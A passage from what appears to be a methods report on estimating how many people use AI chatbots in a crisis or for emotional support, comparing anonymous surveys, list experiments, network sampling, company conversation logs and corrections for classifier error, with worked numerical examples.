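| | Direct question | Ballot-bag | Double list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 8.7% (0.6) | 13.2% (0.8) | 15.3% (2.7) |
| Women | 1.2% (0.1) | 2.1% (0.2) | 2.0% (1.5) |

Among men, both concealed methods gave clearly higher figures than the direct question, and the ballot's standard error was less than a third of the list's. Among women, the ballot showed that the direct question's figure was too low, assuming the women answered the ballot honestly, but the list could not distinguish 2% from zero even with 6,191 respondents. The women's results are more relevant to crisis use because the behaviour was so rare among them.

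The experiment also shows why a second list is useful. Crépon and colleagues ran another double list about whether other members of the household were preparing to migrate irregularly. One list gave an estimate of 8.0% and the other 16.5%, a difference too large to be due to chance. A researcher with only one of these lists would not have known that the estimate was unreliable.

A school or clinic could use the same procedure to ask whether people had told a chatbot that they wanted to die. Researchers would have to record any background information they needed, such as year group, on the ballots themselves, because they could not match them to the rest of the questionnaire. The Egyptian team used coloured paper to mark who had been offered a place on a programme. They also lost bags containing about 9% of the ballots. In a school, pupils could tick "yes" as a joke without being identified,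 and, as with any anonymous survey, staff could not follow up an individual answer.

No one has yet shown that the ballot-bag improves on a well-run web survey. In the Egyptian study, people who were asked directly had to tell an interviewer about a plan to break the law. Someone filling in a web form alone faces less pressure, but may still worry that the researchers will be able to identify them, a fear the bag removes.

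### When a plain questionnaire is better

*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025), a review of methods for reducing social desirability bias, separates three reasons for hiding the truth. People may fear practical consequences such as punishment, worry about what others will think, or find it painful to admit something to themselves. List experiments and randomized response can help with the first two. They don't help when someone cannot accept that they depend on a companion app, because these methods only hide the answer from other people.

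The review recommends randomized response for very sensitive or legally risky behaviour if respondents can follow complicated instructions. It suggests list experiments for people who fear judgement but would struggle with randomized response, and simple guarantees of anonymity for those who would struggle with either method. The advice takes sensible account of respondents' motives, but it relies on thin evidence that list experiments make answers more accurate.

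Bursztyn and colleagues found only two studies that compared list experiments with records of what each respondent had actually done, and in both the list was less accurate than a direct question. In a study of tax evasion by firms in Uganda, about 18% of reported evasion was false with the list and 5% with direct questions. In the other study, on voting, some people gave a plausible number without properly working through the list. These two studies cannot settle how lists would perform for chatbot use, but they show that, as with the crosswise model, a higher estimate does not prove that people answered more honestly.

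Even without these doubts, lists would be impractical in many cases because they need such large samples. If the totals have a standard deviation of 1, a single list given to a sample of *n* people beats a direct question only when underreporting exceeds about 2/√*n*. If half of all users deny their use, the list needs more than about 400 people at a true prevalence of 20%, about 1,600 at 10% and about 160,000 at 1%. These figures assume that everyone answers the list honestly and carefully.

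They also assume that half of users would still deny their use when asked directly. If an anonymous web form reduced that share to a fifth, then at a prevalence of 20% the list would need about 2,400 people to be more accurate than the direct question, six times as many as before. But Bursztyn and colleagues warn that emphasizing anonymity can make a question seem more threatening.

A list experiment is therefore worth considering when the behaviour is common, the sample runs to several thousand and people have good reason to distrust whoever is asking. A university that wants to know how many of its students use companion apps for emotional support might meet all three conditions, and it should use double lists with placebo items. If the students feared formal punishment and had time to learn the procedure, randomized response would need fewer respondents. For a general survey of adults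 or any estimate of crisis use, an anonymous questionnaire is the better choice.

Researchers can try to make that questionnaire easier to answer honestly by starting with a short statement such as "People use chatbots for many reasons, including when they are having a hard time." The evidence that this helps is mixed, according to the same review, and a long or moralising introduction can backfire. Testing the statement on a random half of the sample would cost almost nothing.

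## Reaching hidden users through the people they know

Direct questions, randomized response and list experiments need a sample, and a general sample contains few people who use a chatbot in a crisis. Researchers who study other hidden groups, such as people who inject drugs, often rely on social ties instead. In respondent-driven sampling, members of the group recruit each other. In the network scale-up method, ordinary people report how many members of the group they know. No published study appears to have used either method to estimate how many people use AI in crisis or for sensitive needs, so the evidence on accuracy comes from other uses of these methods.

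### Recruiting by coupon

In *Respondent-Driven Sampling*, Heckathorn (1997) called a population hidden when it has no sampling frame and publicly admitting membership could threaten a person. Researchers had long found such people by asking participants to refer their friends, which favours people with many friends. Heckathorn's version of this method aims to reduce that bias.

Researchers choose a few starting participants, called seeds, often through a clinic or a public venue. Each seed completes an interview and receives numbered coupons, typically three, to give to others in the group. Researchers interview whoever brings in a coupon, then give that person coupons too. Participants usually earn one reward for taking part and another for each recruit. The coupon limit keeps a popular seed from filling the sample with friends, so recruitment has to pass through more waves. After enough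 waves, the make-up of the sample should no longer depend on who the seeds were.

People with many contacts are still easier to reach. Volz and Heckathorn (2008), in *Probability Based Estimation Theory for Respondent Driven Sampling*, show that if ties are mutual and people recruit at random from their contacts, the chance of reaching someone is proportional to their number of contacts in the group. They therefore weight each respondent by the inverse of that number, *d*:

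estimated share = (sum of 1/*d* for respondents with the trait) / (sum of 1/*d* for all respondents)

Suppose four members of a companion-app community take part. Two have told the app that they wanted to die, and each knows 2 other members. The other two have not, and each knows 10. The raw share is 50%, but the weighted share is

(1/2 + 1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 + 1/10 + 1/10) = 1/1.2 ≈ 83%

Someone with 10 contacts has five times as many people who could give them a coupon as someone with 2. Suppose a community has 500 people with the trait, who have 2 contacts each, and 100 people without it, who have 10 contacts each. Both groups have 1,000 contacts in total, so coupons reach them equally often. Half the sample therefore has the trait, although the true share is 500 out of 600, or 83%.

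The weights depend on people counting their contacts correctly. If the two isolated members actually knew 3 others each, the estimate would fall to 77%. *A review of reported network degree and recruitment characteristics* (Avery, Macpherson and colleagues, 2021) examined 53 of these samples, with 36,547 participants, and found that the reported contact counts were severely skewed, and imprecise for people with more than 15 contacts.

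The 83% is a share of a connected group, and the formula would give the same percentage whether that group had 600 members or 600,000, so researchers need another source for the group's size. *One-step estimation of networked population size* estimates it by adding capture-recapture, which uses the overlap between samples.

### How accurate the estimates are

*Assessing respondent-driven sampling* (Goel and Salganik, 2010) simulated the method on 85 real social networks. Eighty-four were friendship networks in US schools, and the other linked 4,430 people in Colorado Springs, many of them sex workers, drug injectors or their partners. The simulations assumed favorable conditions, in which everyone recruited at random, accepted every invitation and reported their contacts correctly. Across 10,000 simulated samples of 500 people on each network, the estimates were almost exactly right on average.

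However, individual estimates varied widely. The median variance inflation was 5.9 in the schools and 11.0 in Colorado Springs, so a sample of 500 in Colorado Springs was about as precise as a random sample of 45. Friends tend to resemble each other, so a chain that enters one circle of friends keeps adding similar people. The usual 95% confidence intervals were much too narrow, typically containing the true value only 62% of the time in the schools and 52% in Colorado Springs.

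Researchers had planned for much less variance inflation; all 91 studies in a review cited by Goel and Salganik assumed a value below 2.5. *An empirical examination of respondent driven sampling design effects*, which uses data from nine field studies in six countries, also warns that doubling the sample may not be enough. With an inflation of 5 to 10, estimating a prevalence of 1% with a standard error of 0.25 percentage points would take 8,000 to 16,000 people. That is far fewer than Warner's spinner method would take, but people in respondent-driven sampling still have to answer the sensitive question directly.

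Weighting made little difference in the schools, because most traits were only weakly related to how many friends a student had. In Colorado Springs, it cut the typical error by 6 to 13 points for three traits, such as unemployment, that were more closely related to how many contacts a person had. Loneliness is one reason people use companion apps, so weighting could also matter when estimating their use.

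Weighting can't fix every bias in who gets recruited, as a field test in Uganda shows. McCreesh, Frost and colleagues (2012), in *Evaluation of Respondent-Driven Sampling*, recruited 927 men from a population of 2,402 male heads of household whose characteristics they already knew. Men under 30 made up 22.2% of the population but only 13.7% of the sample, and the Volz–Heckathorn weights moved the figure slightly further away, to 13.4%. Interviews suggested that recruiters didn't think of young unmarried men as household heads. Richer men were also underrepresented, probably because the reward was soap, salt or school books worth about a dollar. The weights adjust for how many people each man knew, which had little to do with either problem.

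Overall, weighting brought only 31% to 37% of the estimates closer to the truth, depending on the formula and sample size. McCreesh and colleagues concluded that the method should count as a "(potentially superior)" form of convenience sampling. Their test was also easy, since people rarely hide that they head a household. People recruiting for a study of "AI use in a crisis" could disagree more about who qualifies. They might think of a friend with an AI boyfriend but not of one who asks ChatGPT about panic attacks.

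A study of AI users would probably recruit online, which brings further problems. Maslovskaya, Perfetti Villa and colleagues (2026), in *Respondent-Driven Sampling with Probability-Based Seeds*, tried this with people aged 18 to 24 in the UK, starting from a randomly recruited panel. Of the 183 seeds who agreed to recruit others, 73.2% brought in nobody, while three seeds' chains supplied 91.8% of the 2,229 recruits. People were sharing survey links on Reddit, and at least one post explained how to get round the age check. Of the 1,544 recruits from the three large chains who replied to a later request for their date of birth, 54% gave one that didn't match the age they had first reported. Most of the mismatched ages were still between 18 and 24, and some may reflect mistakes or a wish for privacy.

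### Do these users know each other?

A chain of coupons can only reach people whom someone else recognises as members of the group. If ties form at random and each member knows an average of *c* others, the largest connected part of the group contains a share *S* of its members, where

*S* = 1 − e^(−*cS*)

Volz and Heckathorn note that with five ties per person, 99% of a group's members are connected. With two, about 80% are. With one or fewer, the group breaks into small fragments and no referral chain can cross it. Real friendships cluster, so a real group needs more ties per person to connect the same share of its members.

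Companion-app communities might pass this test. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) recruited interviewees through eight Reddit forums, including r/MyBoyfriendIsAI and r/ILoveMyReplika, and acknowledged that this could miss people who use companions more privately. However, the method requires both people to know each other, so reading the same forum doesn't count as a tie. Researchers could count a tie only when two members have exchanged private messages in the past month, and run a small pilot to see how many such contacts people have.

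Coupon recruitment would probably fail among people who confide in ChatGPT alone at night, because too few of them know about each other. Suppose one adult in ten does this, everyone has 20 close friends, and each user tells two of them. The average user then has two friends who also do it but knows about only 0.2 of them. Even if every known user accepted a coupon, ten seeds would bring in only two or three people before the chains died out. This example may also overestimate disclosure, since most of the young users in the November 2025 survey had told nobody, so nobody could knowingly hand them a coupon. *Mental Health and Substance Use among Bisexual Youth and Non-Youth in Ontario* reports the same limitation in its respondent-driven sample, which could not include people who knew no other bisexual person or were not "out" to their contacts.

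Some interview studies of AI users have recruited partly through referrals, without applying weights. *From Content to Strategy* (2026) recruited 26 people who had asked AI for advice on communicating with others, using social media posts and snowball sampling, in which participants suggest other participants. *My Dataset of Love* (2025), a study of romantic relationships with AI, also used snowball sampling and had difficulty recruiting, partly because people were suspicious of the research. Referrals can be enough to find a few dozen willing interviewees, but that doesn't show that referral chains would continue for many waves.

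Researchers could make up for the missing ties between crisis users by recruiting through a more visible trait, such as being a student, and asking about crisis use in private. For students, though, a random sample from the university's list would need far fewer people than respondent-driven sampling. That method makes most sense for connected groups that have no list, such as companion-app communities. The coupon should then advertise a study of companion apps in general, because a coupon for "people who have felt suicidal" would reveal something about both the person who gives it and the person who uses it.

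### Counting users among acquaintances

The network scale-up method doesn't need users to know each other. Researchers ask a random sample of the public how many people they know who belong to the hidden group, then divide by the number of people they know altogether:

prevalence = users whom respondents know / all the people respondents know

*Generalizing the Network Scale-Up Method* (Feehan and Salganik, 2014) gives an example in which respondents have 100,000 connections in total, 5,000 of them to people who inject drugs, so an estimated 5% of the population injects drugs. Multiplying that share by the size of the population gives the estimated number of people who inject drugs.

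Few people can say how many others they know, so researchers ask about groups of known size, such as doctors or widowers. If 0.5% of the population are doctors and respondents know an average of 1.5 doctors, they know about 300 people each.

Asking people about their contacts is a great advantage when the behaviour is rare. If 0.15% of people had told a chatbot that they planned to end their life, a direct survey of 1,000 people would include one or two such people. If each respondent knew 300 people, the same 1,000 respondents would have about 450 connections to people who had done this, and they wouldn't have to admit anything about themselves.

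But the contacts would have to know. Scale-up researchers use the term transmission error for what happens when they don't. Feehan and Salganik show how far it distorts the result. If the survey covers the whole population and nobody is wrongly reported as a user,

expected estimate = true prevalence × visibility × contact ratio

Visibility is the share of users' contacts who know about the behaviour and would report it. The contact ratio is the average number of people a user knows divided by the average for everyone. If 10% of people confide in a chatbot, 5% of their contacts know and would report it, and users have 20% fewer contacts than average, the estimate is 10% × 0.05 × 0.8, or 0.4%.

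Researchers can correct the estimate by dividing by visibility, if they can measure it. Haghdoost, Ahmadi Gohari and colleagues (2018), in *A review of methods to estimate the visibility factor for bias correction*, collected values from 15 studies and reports, and some of them differ enormously:

| Group | Visibility | Estimate must be multiplied by |
|---|---|---|
| Heavy drug users, Curitiba, Brazil | 76% | 1.3 |
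| Women who had a therapeutic abortion, Iran | 60% | 1.7 |
| Women who had an intentional abortion, Iran | 8% | 12.5 |
| Men who have sex with men, Japan | 1.4% | 71 |

Confiding in a chatbot is probably among the least visible behaviors. If 63.3% of users tell nobody, as in the youth survey, and the rest each tell three of their 300 contacts, visibility is about 0.37%, and the estimate must be multiplied by about 270. A small error in visibility would then change the estimate greatly. If those users told two people instead of three, the multiplier would rise to about 410. Crisis use may be harder to see than use of the app itself. In Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), 39% of companion users said they had told AI things they would not tell other people. Their friends might know they use a companion without knowing what they tell it.

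The main way to measure visibility is the "game of contacts". Researchers ask members of the hidden group how many people they know with certain first names, and how many of those people know about the behaviour. This requires a sample of the hidden group, which researchers usually obtain through respondent-driven sampling, so the lack of ties between users is again a problem. A sample from companion forums would probably include people who are more open about their use than most users, which would overstate visibility and make the corrected estimate too low. Feehan and Salganik also cite research showing that people tend to overestimate how much others know about them, which would lower the estimate further.

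Wrong guesses inflate the estimate. Suppose the true prevalence is 0.15% and visibility is 5%. Correct reports then make up 0.0075% of all contacts. If respondents also wrongly name one in 1,000 other contacts, perhaps because a friend is unhappy and often uses ChatGPT, total reports rise to about 0.11% of contacts. Dividing by 0.05 to adjust for visibility gives an estimate of about 2.2%, 14 times the true figure.

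Respondents may also hide what they know about their friends. *Estimating the Sizes of Populations at High Risk for HIV* describes combining the scale-up method with randomized response to protect them. That could help if people were reluctant to expose a friend, but not if they didn't know the friend confided in a chatbot.

Age also complicates the estimates, because adults in a survey may know few teenagers. *Methodological considerations in using the Network Scale Up (NSU)* shows a similar problem in estimates of abortion, which also concerns a particular age group and sex. When researchers assumed that respondents' contacts had the same mix of ages and sexes as the population, the estimates differed from direct answers by 33% for male respondents and 84% for female respondents. Using data on the actual mix reduced the difference to 5% or less. However, the direct answers may have been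 too low, since women have reasons to conceal an abortion.

The closest application to crisis use is a study of suicide in Iran's Kermanshah Province, *Size Estimation of Under-Reported Suicides and Suicide Attempts*. Moradinazar, Najafi and colleagues (2019) surveyed 500 people and estimated that official records included only 58.4% of suicide deaths. Relatives and neighbours usually hear about a death, even when they disagree about the cause, but a conversation with a chatbot may be recorded only in the user's account. For AI, the scale-up method is better suited to things friends can see, such as someone openly describing a chatbot as their partner.

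## Counting conversations in company logs

A company that runs a chatbot usually has records of its conversations, so it can count those involving a crisis or sensitive need without asking users to disclose them. The company chooses accounts and dates, draws a sample, removes conversations it considers irrelevant, labels the rest and adds up the labels by conversation or by user. Each step can change the result, even if every label is correct.

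### Sampling and adding up

A company that wants to know what share of its users are in crisis has to sample users, not conversations. Suppose a service has 100,000 users in a week, each with 20 conversations, and 150 of them (0.15%) show signs of suicidal intent in two of their 20. If the company samples users and labels everything they wrote, it will find 0.15% on average. If it samples one conversation in ten instead, the chance of catching at least one of an affected user's two conversations is

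1 − 0.9² = 19%

It will therefore identify about 28 of the 150. About 87,800 users will have at least one conversation in the sample, so the apparent share of users is 0.03%, a fifth of the true share. The share of conversations is 0.015% under either plan.

Adding up messages by user also multiplies false alarms. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one message in 10,000 and each user sends 50 messages a week. If a single flagged message is enough to count someone, the share of unaffected users whom the company wrongly counts each week is

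1 − 0.9999⁵⁰ ≈ 0.5%

That is more than three times the true 0.15%, although the same mistakes add only 0.01 percentage points to the share of messages. Requiring two flagged messages would remove nearly all these false alarms if they occur independently. It would also exclude anyone who mentioned suicide once and then changed the subject.

### OpenAI's October 2025 estimates

The most widely quoted log figures come from OpenAI, which reported in October 2025 that 0.15% of weekly users showed explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, 0.07% showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. Because some users appear in more than one category, the share showing at least one of these signs is below the 0.37% sum. It would be 0.15% if the categories overlapped as much as possible.

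The categories leave out some kinds of crisis. OpenAI chose psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms, and it thought its work on suicide already addressed the most acute form of depression. Someone having a severe panic attack, or too depressed to get out of bed but not talking about suicide, might therefore not appear in any of the three shares. The attachment category is also narrow, covering signs of exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of a person's relationships, well-being or obligations. A lonely user who chats every evening but still sees friends would probably not count. This is one reason the attachment share can be so far below the 10% of US adults who told Pew Research Center that they use chatbots for emotional support or advice.

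The Australian Psychological Society applied the percentages to the more than 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had at the time and estimated that about 560,000 people showed possible signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million showed signs of suicidal planning or intent. These are weekly figures for late 2025. Applying the same rates to a later number of users would assume that newer users resemble earlier ones and that people would tell a different version of ChatGPT the same things.

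OpenAI warned that the estimates "may change materially" as it refines its definitions and methods and as users' behaviour changes. Readers have little basis for judging how large the changes might be, because OpenAI did not state in the announcement how many users or messages it sampled, which dates it covered, how accurate the classifier was or how wide the margins of error are. It also gave no breakdown by age or country. Rounding matters too when figures are this small. The share of messages with possible signs of psychosis or mania, which OpenAI gave as 0.01%, could be from 0.005% to 0.015%, a threefold range.

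The announcement's other accuracy figures are about ChatGPT's responses, so they don't show how often the classifier behind the prevalence estimates recognises a user in crisis. Clinicians agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether responses were desirable. In three automated tests using deliberately difficult conversations, the new version of GPT-5 responded as OpenAI wanted between 91% and 97% of the time. OpenAI does acknowledge that catching a useful share of conversations with users in crisis means tolerating some false positives.

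A series of comparable estimates would at least show whether the problem is growing. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), published in February, described new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health but contained no new prevalence figure. Earlier data is also scarce. According to The New York Times, OpenAI had never studied users' emotional attachment to ChatGPT before the research it began with MIT in 2024.

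### Teenagers' use and safety alerts

OpenAI released its first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026. Teenagers average less than 15 minutes a day on it, and fewer than 2% use it for more than three hours straight, according to a Reuters story published by Geo News, *OpenAI says teens use ChatGPT for under 15 minutes a day* (2026). The story doesn't include a figure for how many teenagers show signs of crisis.

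Time spent is a poor substitute for that figure. Someone can disclose a suicide plan in two minutes, while someone else may spend three hours revising for an exam. The average also doesn't show how unevenly teenagers use the service. If 2% of them spent three hours on it every day, they would account for 3.6 minutes of the daily average. If that average were 15 minutes, their use would make up nearly a quarter of all the time spent.

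The count also depends on knowing who is a teenager. OpenAI's *Helping teens learn, plan, and shape the future of AI* describes a version of ChatGPT that the company automatically applies to accounts identified as under 18. That version limits conversations on sensitive topics, so some teenagers have a reason to pass as adults. If they succeed, a report on teenagers' use may miss the users who most want to discuss those topics.

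OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) reported that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it for learning, information, skill-building or productivity in a given week. The share who use it for emotional support could still be more than one in ten, because a teenager who asks about algebra on Monday and self-harm on Thursday counts toward the nine in ten.

Companies also count the safety alerts they send. ChatGPT can notify parents when a linked teenage account shows signs of danger, but the number of notifications depends heavily on how the feature works. For the *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment*, testers at Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent and received no alerts.

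Geo News reports that OpenAI disputed the test, saying that accounts can take hours to link and that much of the testing may have finished before the controls were active. Common Sense Media replied that some accounts had been linked for long enough, and that alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of conversations on sensitive topics. A dozen test accounts can't establish how often real alerts fail. But if the feature needs weeks of history, a count of alerts would miss teenagers whose crisis is sudden, and the count would rise if OpenAI required less history.

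Counts that rely on human reviewers are limited by staffing. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes a "tiny group" that has to go through millions of ChatGPT messages and cannot keep up. If a system flags 10,000 conversations and reviewers have time to read 2,000, of which they confirm 900, that count mostly reflects the number of reviewers. The company can estimate that about 4,500 of the flagged conversations are real cases if the reviewers picked the 2,000 at random, but not if they read the most alarming ones first.

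### Anthropic's study of emotional conversations

Anthropic has published much more about its method. *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship* (2025) classed 2.9% of about 4.5 million conversations from Free and Pro accounts as "affective". These were personal exchanges in which someone had an emotional or psychological need, such as for relationship advice, coaching, counselling, companionship, or romantic or sexual roleplay. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations.

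The details are in Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025). The team drew 4,459,238 conversations at random from 6 to 18 April 2025 and had a language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, label them. One instruction asked whether the main purpose was to generate content, such as a social media post or a work document, and the team removed conversations where the answer was yes. Another gave the model a list of affective categories and asked it to choose all that applied. Among roleplay conversations, the team kept only those with at least four messages from the user. That left 131,484 conversations. (Anthropic used Clio, a tool that reports patterns without showing staff individual conversations.)

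With a sample this large, the standard error of the 2.9% figure is less than 0.01 percentage points. The figure includes a counselling category that covers everything from ordinary stress at work to serious mental illness, and no category is specific to suicidal intent or psychosis. Anthropic also deliberately left the reinforcement of delusions to a separate study. The 2.9% therefore cannot be used to estimate how many conversations involve a crisis, and comparing it with OpenAI's 0.15% does not show which chatbot has more users in danger.

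The 2.9% does not cover all sensitive use either. Anthropic separately used the model to classify whether each of 116,015 conversations was emotionally significant to the user. Of the emotionally significant conversations, 86% also fell into an affective category. The rest often involved requests for medical information, dream interpretation or poetry analysis, which the team had chosen to exclude. If that 86% held across the main sample, counting every emotionally significant conversation would raise the 2.9% to at most about 3.4%. That would still leave out private health questions that the model did not classify as emotionally significant.

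To check the labels, three people practised on 11 conversations, settled their disagreements, and then labelled 100 more independently. They agreed with the model 93.9% of the time on whether a conversation was content creation and 84.3% of the time on the type of affective conversation. Both results passed Anthropic's threshold of 80%, but that is lenient for a category this uncommon. If the model wrongly labelled 1% of the other 4.3 million conversations as affective, about 43,000 of the 131,484 would be errors.

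The agreement rates can't show whether this happened, because they don't separate false alarms from missed cases. The 100 conversations also came from users who had opted in to sharing data, for example by submitting feedback or reporting a bug. People may be less willing to share a conversation about wanting to die.

Anthropic's results suggest that some professional work was counted as counselling. The model's instructions excluded writing case summaries from counselling, yet Anthropic found that some people in counselling conversations were using Claude to create clinical documentation and draft assessment materials. Such conversations inflate the count of people seeking help for themselves.

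The appendix also reports that no affective category averaged more than 1.15 conversations per user in the sample, which Anthropic takes as evidence that a few heavy users did not drive the results. It rightly adds that heavy users may still exist. A random sample of conversations rarely catches the same person twice, even when that person returns often. If every affected user had *m* such conversations and the sample included a share *f* of all conversations, the average number seen per user in the sample would be

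*mf* / (1 − (1 − *f*)ᵐ)

If each user had ten affective conversations and 3% of conversations were sampled, users in the sample would average 1.14 conversations each. Neither document gives the sampling rate, so the result is compatible with most people having one affective conversation or with many of them having ten. This uncertainty makes it hard to convert 2.9% of conversations into a share of users, which Anthropic did not attempt.

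Other company figures measure related things in different ways. OpenAI's 2025 paper on how people use ChatGPT found that 1.9% of messages were about relationships and personal reflection. The paper drew on over 1.5 million messages from about 130,000 users between May 2024 and July 2025, according to Briefly's *3 things we learned from OpenAI's report on how people use ChatGPT*. Anthropic's 2026 study of people seeking personal guidance from Claude gave a figure of about 6%. Personal guidance is a different category from affective conversation, so the difference between 2.9% and 6% does not show that emotional use of Claude doubled in a year. The 1.9% figure is a share of messages and the 2.9% figure is a share of conversations, so comparing them does not show that people are more open with Claude than with ChatGPT.

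### What exclusions remove

Anthropic had a good reason to screen out content creation. In a pilot on public WildChat conversations, the affective categories picked up advertisements for coaching businesses, sample assessment reports and edits to fiction, none of which involved users talking about their own feelings. But the same screen could remove a conversation in which a user asks for a short story about a character whose suicide matches the user's own plans. The four-message rule could remove one in which a user begins a roleplay, describes real despair in the second message and then leaves.

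A published share can rise or fall after an exclusion, depending on whether the excluded conversations stay in the denominator. Anthropic's 131,484 affective conversations are 2.9% of its original 4.46 million, which includes the conversations it screened out. If a third of that sample was content creation, removing it from the total would raise the share to about 4.4%.

An invented example shows how confusing this can become. Suppose a service has a million conversations in a week, and 2,000 of them show signs of crisis:

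| Conversations kept | Total | Crisis | Share of those kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,000,000 | 2,000 | 0.20% |
| After losing deleted and temporary chats | 900,000 | 1,500 | 0.17% |
| After also removing content creation | 600,000 | 1,350 | 0.23% |
| After also removing very short chats | 400,000 | 1,000 | 0.25% |

The company has lost half the crisis conversations, but their share has gone up because it has lost an even larger proportion of the others. If it divided the remaining 1,000 crisis conversations by the original million, it would report 0.10%. Both figures come from the same labels, and neither matches the true share of 0.20%.

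Some filters remove the conversations that matter most here. Researchers who study AI's effects on jobs often have little use for conversations unrelated to work, so they drop them. In a 2026 reanalysis, the AI Observatory Project found that conversations dropped as "non-work" held more sensitive content than those that were kept. The size of the resulting error depends on how much the filter drops and how different the dropped conversations are:

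overall share = *e* × share among excluded + (1 − *e*) × share among kept

Here *e* is the proportion excluded. If a filter drops 60% of conversations, and 5% of the dropped conversations are sensitive compared with 1% of the rest, the overall share is 3.4%. A researcher who looked only at the remaining work conversations would report 1%. Such data could be excellent for studying employment but useless for estimating the overall share of sensitive conversations.

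A company can check whether its filters remove relevant conversations, with little extra work, by running the same classifier on a random sample of what each filter removes. It should then publish the number of conversations before and after each exclusion and the number of relevant ones it found in the discarded sample. A few hundred discarded conversations would be enough to notice that 5% are sensitive, but crises are rarer and would require a far larger sample.

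### Who is missing from the logs

Anthropic's study covered only Free and Pro accounts, so it missed conversations in which employees confided in Claude through an employer's account. People who suspect that their employer can read their chats probably disclose less. If so, leaving out work accounts slightly raises the average share of sensitive conversations. It still leaves some people in crisis uncounted.

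Deleted and temporary chats are likely to lower the measured share of crisis and other sensitive conversations, because people have most reason to erase the ones they are ashamed of. Suppose 0.2% of conversations involve a crisis, and users delete half of those but only a tenth of all others before the company draws its sample. Crisis conversations will then make up only 0.11% of the remaining logs. A company could avoid this by labelling conversations as they happen and keeping only the totals, but many users would be unhappy to learn that a chat they had deleted was still used in a study.

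Logs from a general-purpose chatbot are also a poor guide to how people use companion apps. Anthropic found that less than 0.1% of conversations involved romantic or sexual roleplay and attributed this to Claude's training, which discourages it. Someone who wants a romantic partner and keeps getting refusals is likely to go elsewhere, so the low figure partly reflects what the product allows. Many smaller apps run on a large company's model, but their conversations would not appear in a sample of Claude.ai or ChatGPT accounts.

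Adding up the companies' counts would not give the number of people affected. If one service has 1,000 users in crisis and another has 400, the total could be from 1,000 to 1,400 people, depending on how many use both. A service may also count someone with two accounts twice, or count a family sharing one account as one person. Account ages may be wrong too. Anthropic describes its results as adult usage because Claude is available only to people aged 18 and over, but someone under 18 who gave a false age would be counted as an adult.

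Company logs don't include conversations with models that people download and run on their own computers. These users are probably a small minority, but people often run a model locally for privacy, which also gives them a reason to share secrets with it. Surveys can reach these users if the question clearly includes local models.

A company may analyze only part of a conversation in its logs. Anthropic's classifiers ignored files and attachments, so someone who uploaded a page from their diary and typed "what do you think?" might look like any other user asking for feedback. The study also covered only text conversations. Anthropic notes OpenAI's finding that emotional topics were more common in voice conversations, which suggests that a text-only count will be too low for a service where many people use voice.

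Future logs could contain much less, because OpenAI plans to encrypt ChatGPT messages on the user's device so that not even the company can read them. Automated systems would detect safety problems, and only serious cases, such as threats to someone's life, might reach a small team of human reviewers. The company could still publish how many cases those systems flagged. But unless some users agreed to share their conversations, its staff could no longer read a random sample of unflagged ones to estimate how many crises the systems had missed.

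## Correcting the count for classifier errors

Suppose 0.15% of the conversations on a service show signs of suicidal intent, and a classifier detects 80% of them (its recall). If its specificity is 99.9%, it flags 0.22% of all conversations, and about 55% of those flags are correct. If its specificity is 99%, it flags 1.1%, and only about 11% are correct. Although the classifier misses a fifth of the conversations that show these signs, the flagged share is about 1.5 times the true share at the higher specificity and more than seven times at the lower one.

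Anyone who knows the classifier's error rates can undo this distortion with a little algebra. Measuring those error rates is much harder.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

Every flagged conversation is either a crisis that the classifier caught or a false alarm, so

flagged share = recall × true share + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true share)

Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (recall + specificity − 1)

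*Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test* (Rogan and Gladen, 1978) sets out this adjustment for medical screening. At the example's lower specificity of 0.99, the adjusted prevalence is (0.011185 + 0.99 − 1)/(0.80 + 0.99 − 1), or 0.15%. The algebra is the same as for Warner's spinner, whose odds the researcher chooses, but the classifier's error rates have to be measured.

The uncorrected figure is too high when the true share is below (1 − specificity)/(2 − recall − specificity) and too low when it is above that threshold, as Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. With a recall of 80% and a specificity of 99.9%, the threshold is about 0.5%. A classifier with those rates would therefore overcount suicidal conversations if their true share were 0.15%. If it were used to detect emotional support and the true share were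 10%, the uncorrected figure would be too low, at about 8.1%.

When the conversations being counted are rare, a small error in the assumed specificity can make the corrected estimate much too high or too low. If the researcher believes specificity is 99% when it is really 98.9%, the formula gives 0.28% instead of the correct 0.15%. If specificity is really 99.1%, the formula gives 0.02%. Errors in recall matter far less. If the researcher believes recall is 80% when it is really 70%, the estimate only falls to 0.13%.

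In a very large log, nearly all the random error in the corrected figure comes from the specificity:

standard error ≈ √(specificity × (1 − specificity)/*m*) / (recall + specificity − 1)

Here *m* is the number of irrelevant conversations that people have checked. With a specificity of 99% and 1,000 checked conversations, the standard error is 0.4 percentage points, more than twice the prevalence. Reducing it to 0.03 points would take about 176,000 conversations, or about 17,000 if specificity were 99.9%. Checking 100 known crises would be enough to measure recall adequately.

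Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) reached the same conclusion at Pinterest in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. The image-sharing site estimates every day what share of views goes to content that breaks its rules. They plan their checks around the number of harmless items, and their rule of thumb is to apply the correction once the false-alarm rate exceeds about a tenth of the measured share. In the example with 99.9% specificity, the false-alarm rate is nearly half the measured share.

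### A correction that falls below zero

The transcript study by McBain and colleagues shows how this can go wrong with real figures. Their classifier flagged 4.90% of conversations under the expansive definition, and they reported a recall of 87% and a specificity of 95%. The formula gives

(0.049 + 0.95 − 1)/(0.87 + 0.95 − 1) = −0.001/0.82 ≈ −0.1%

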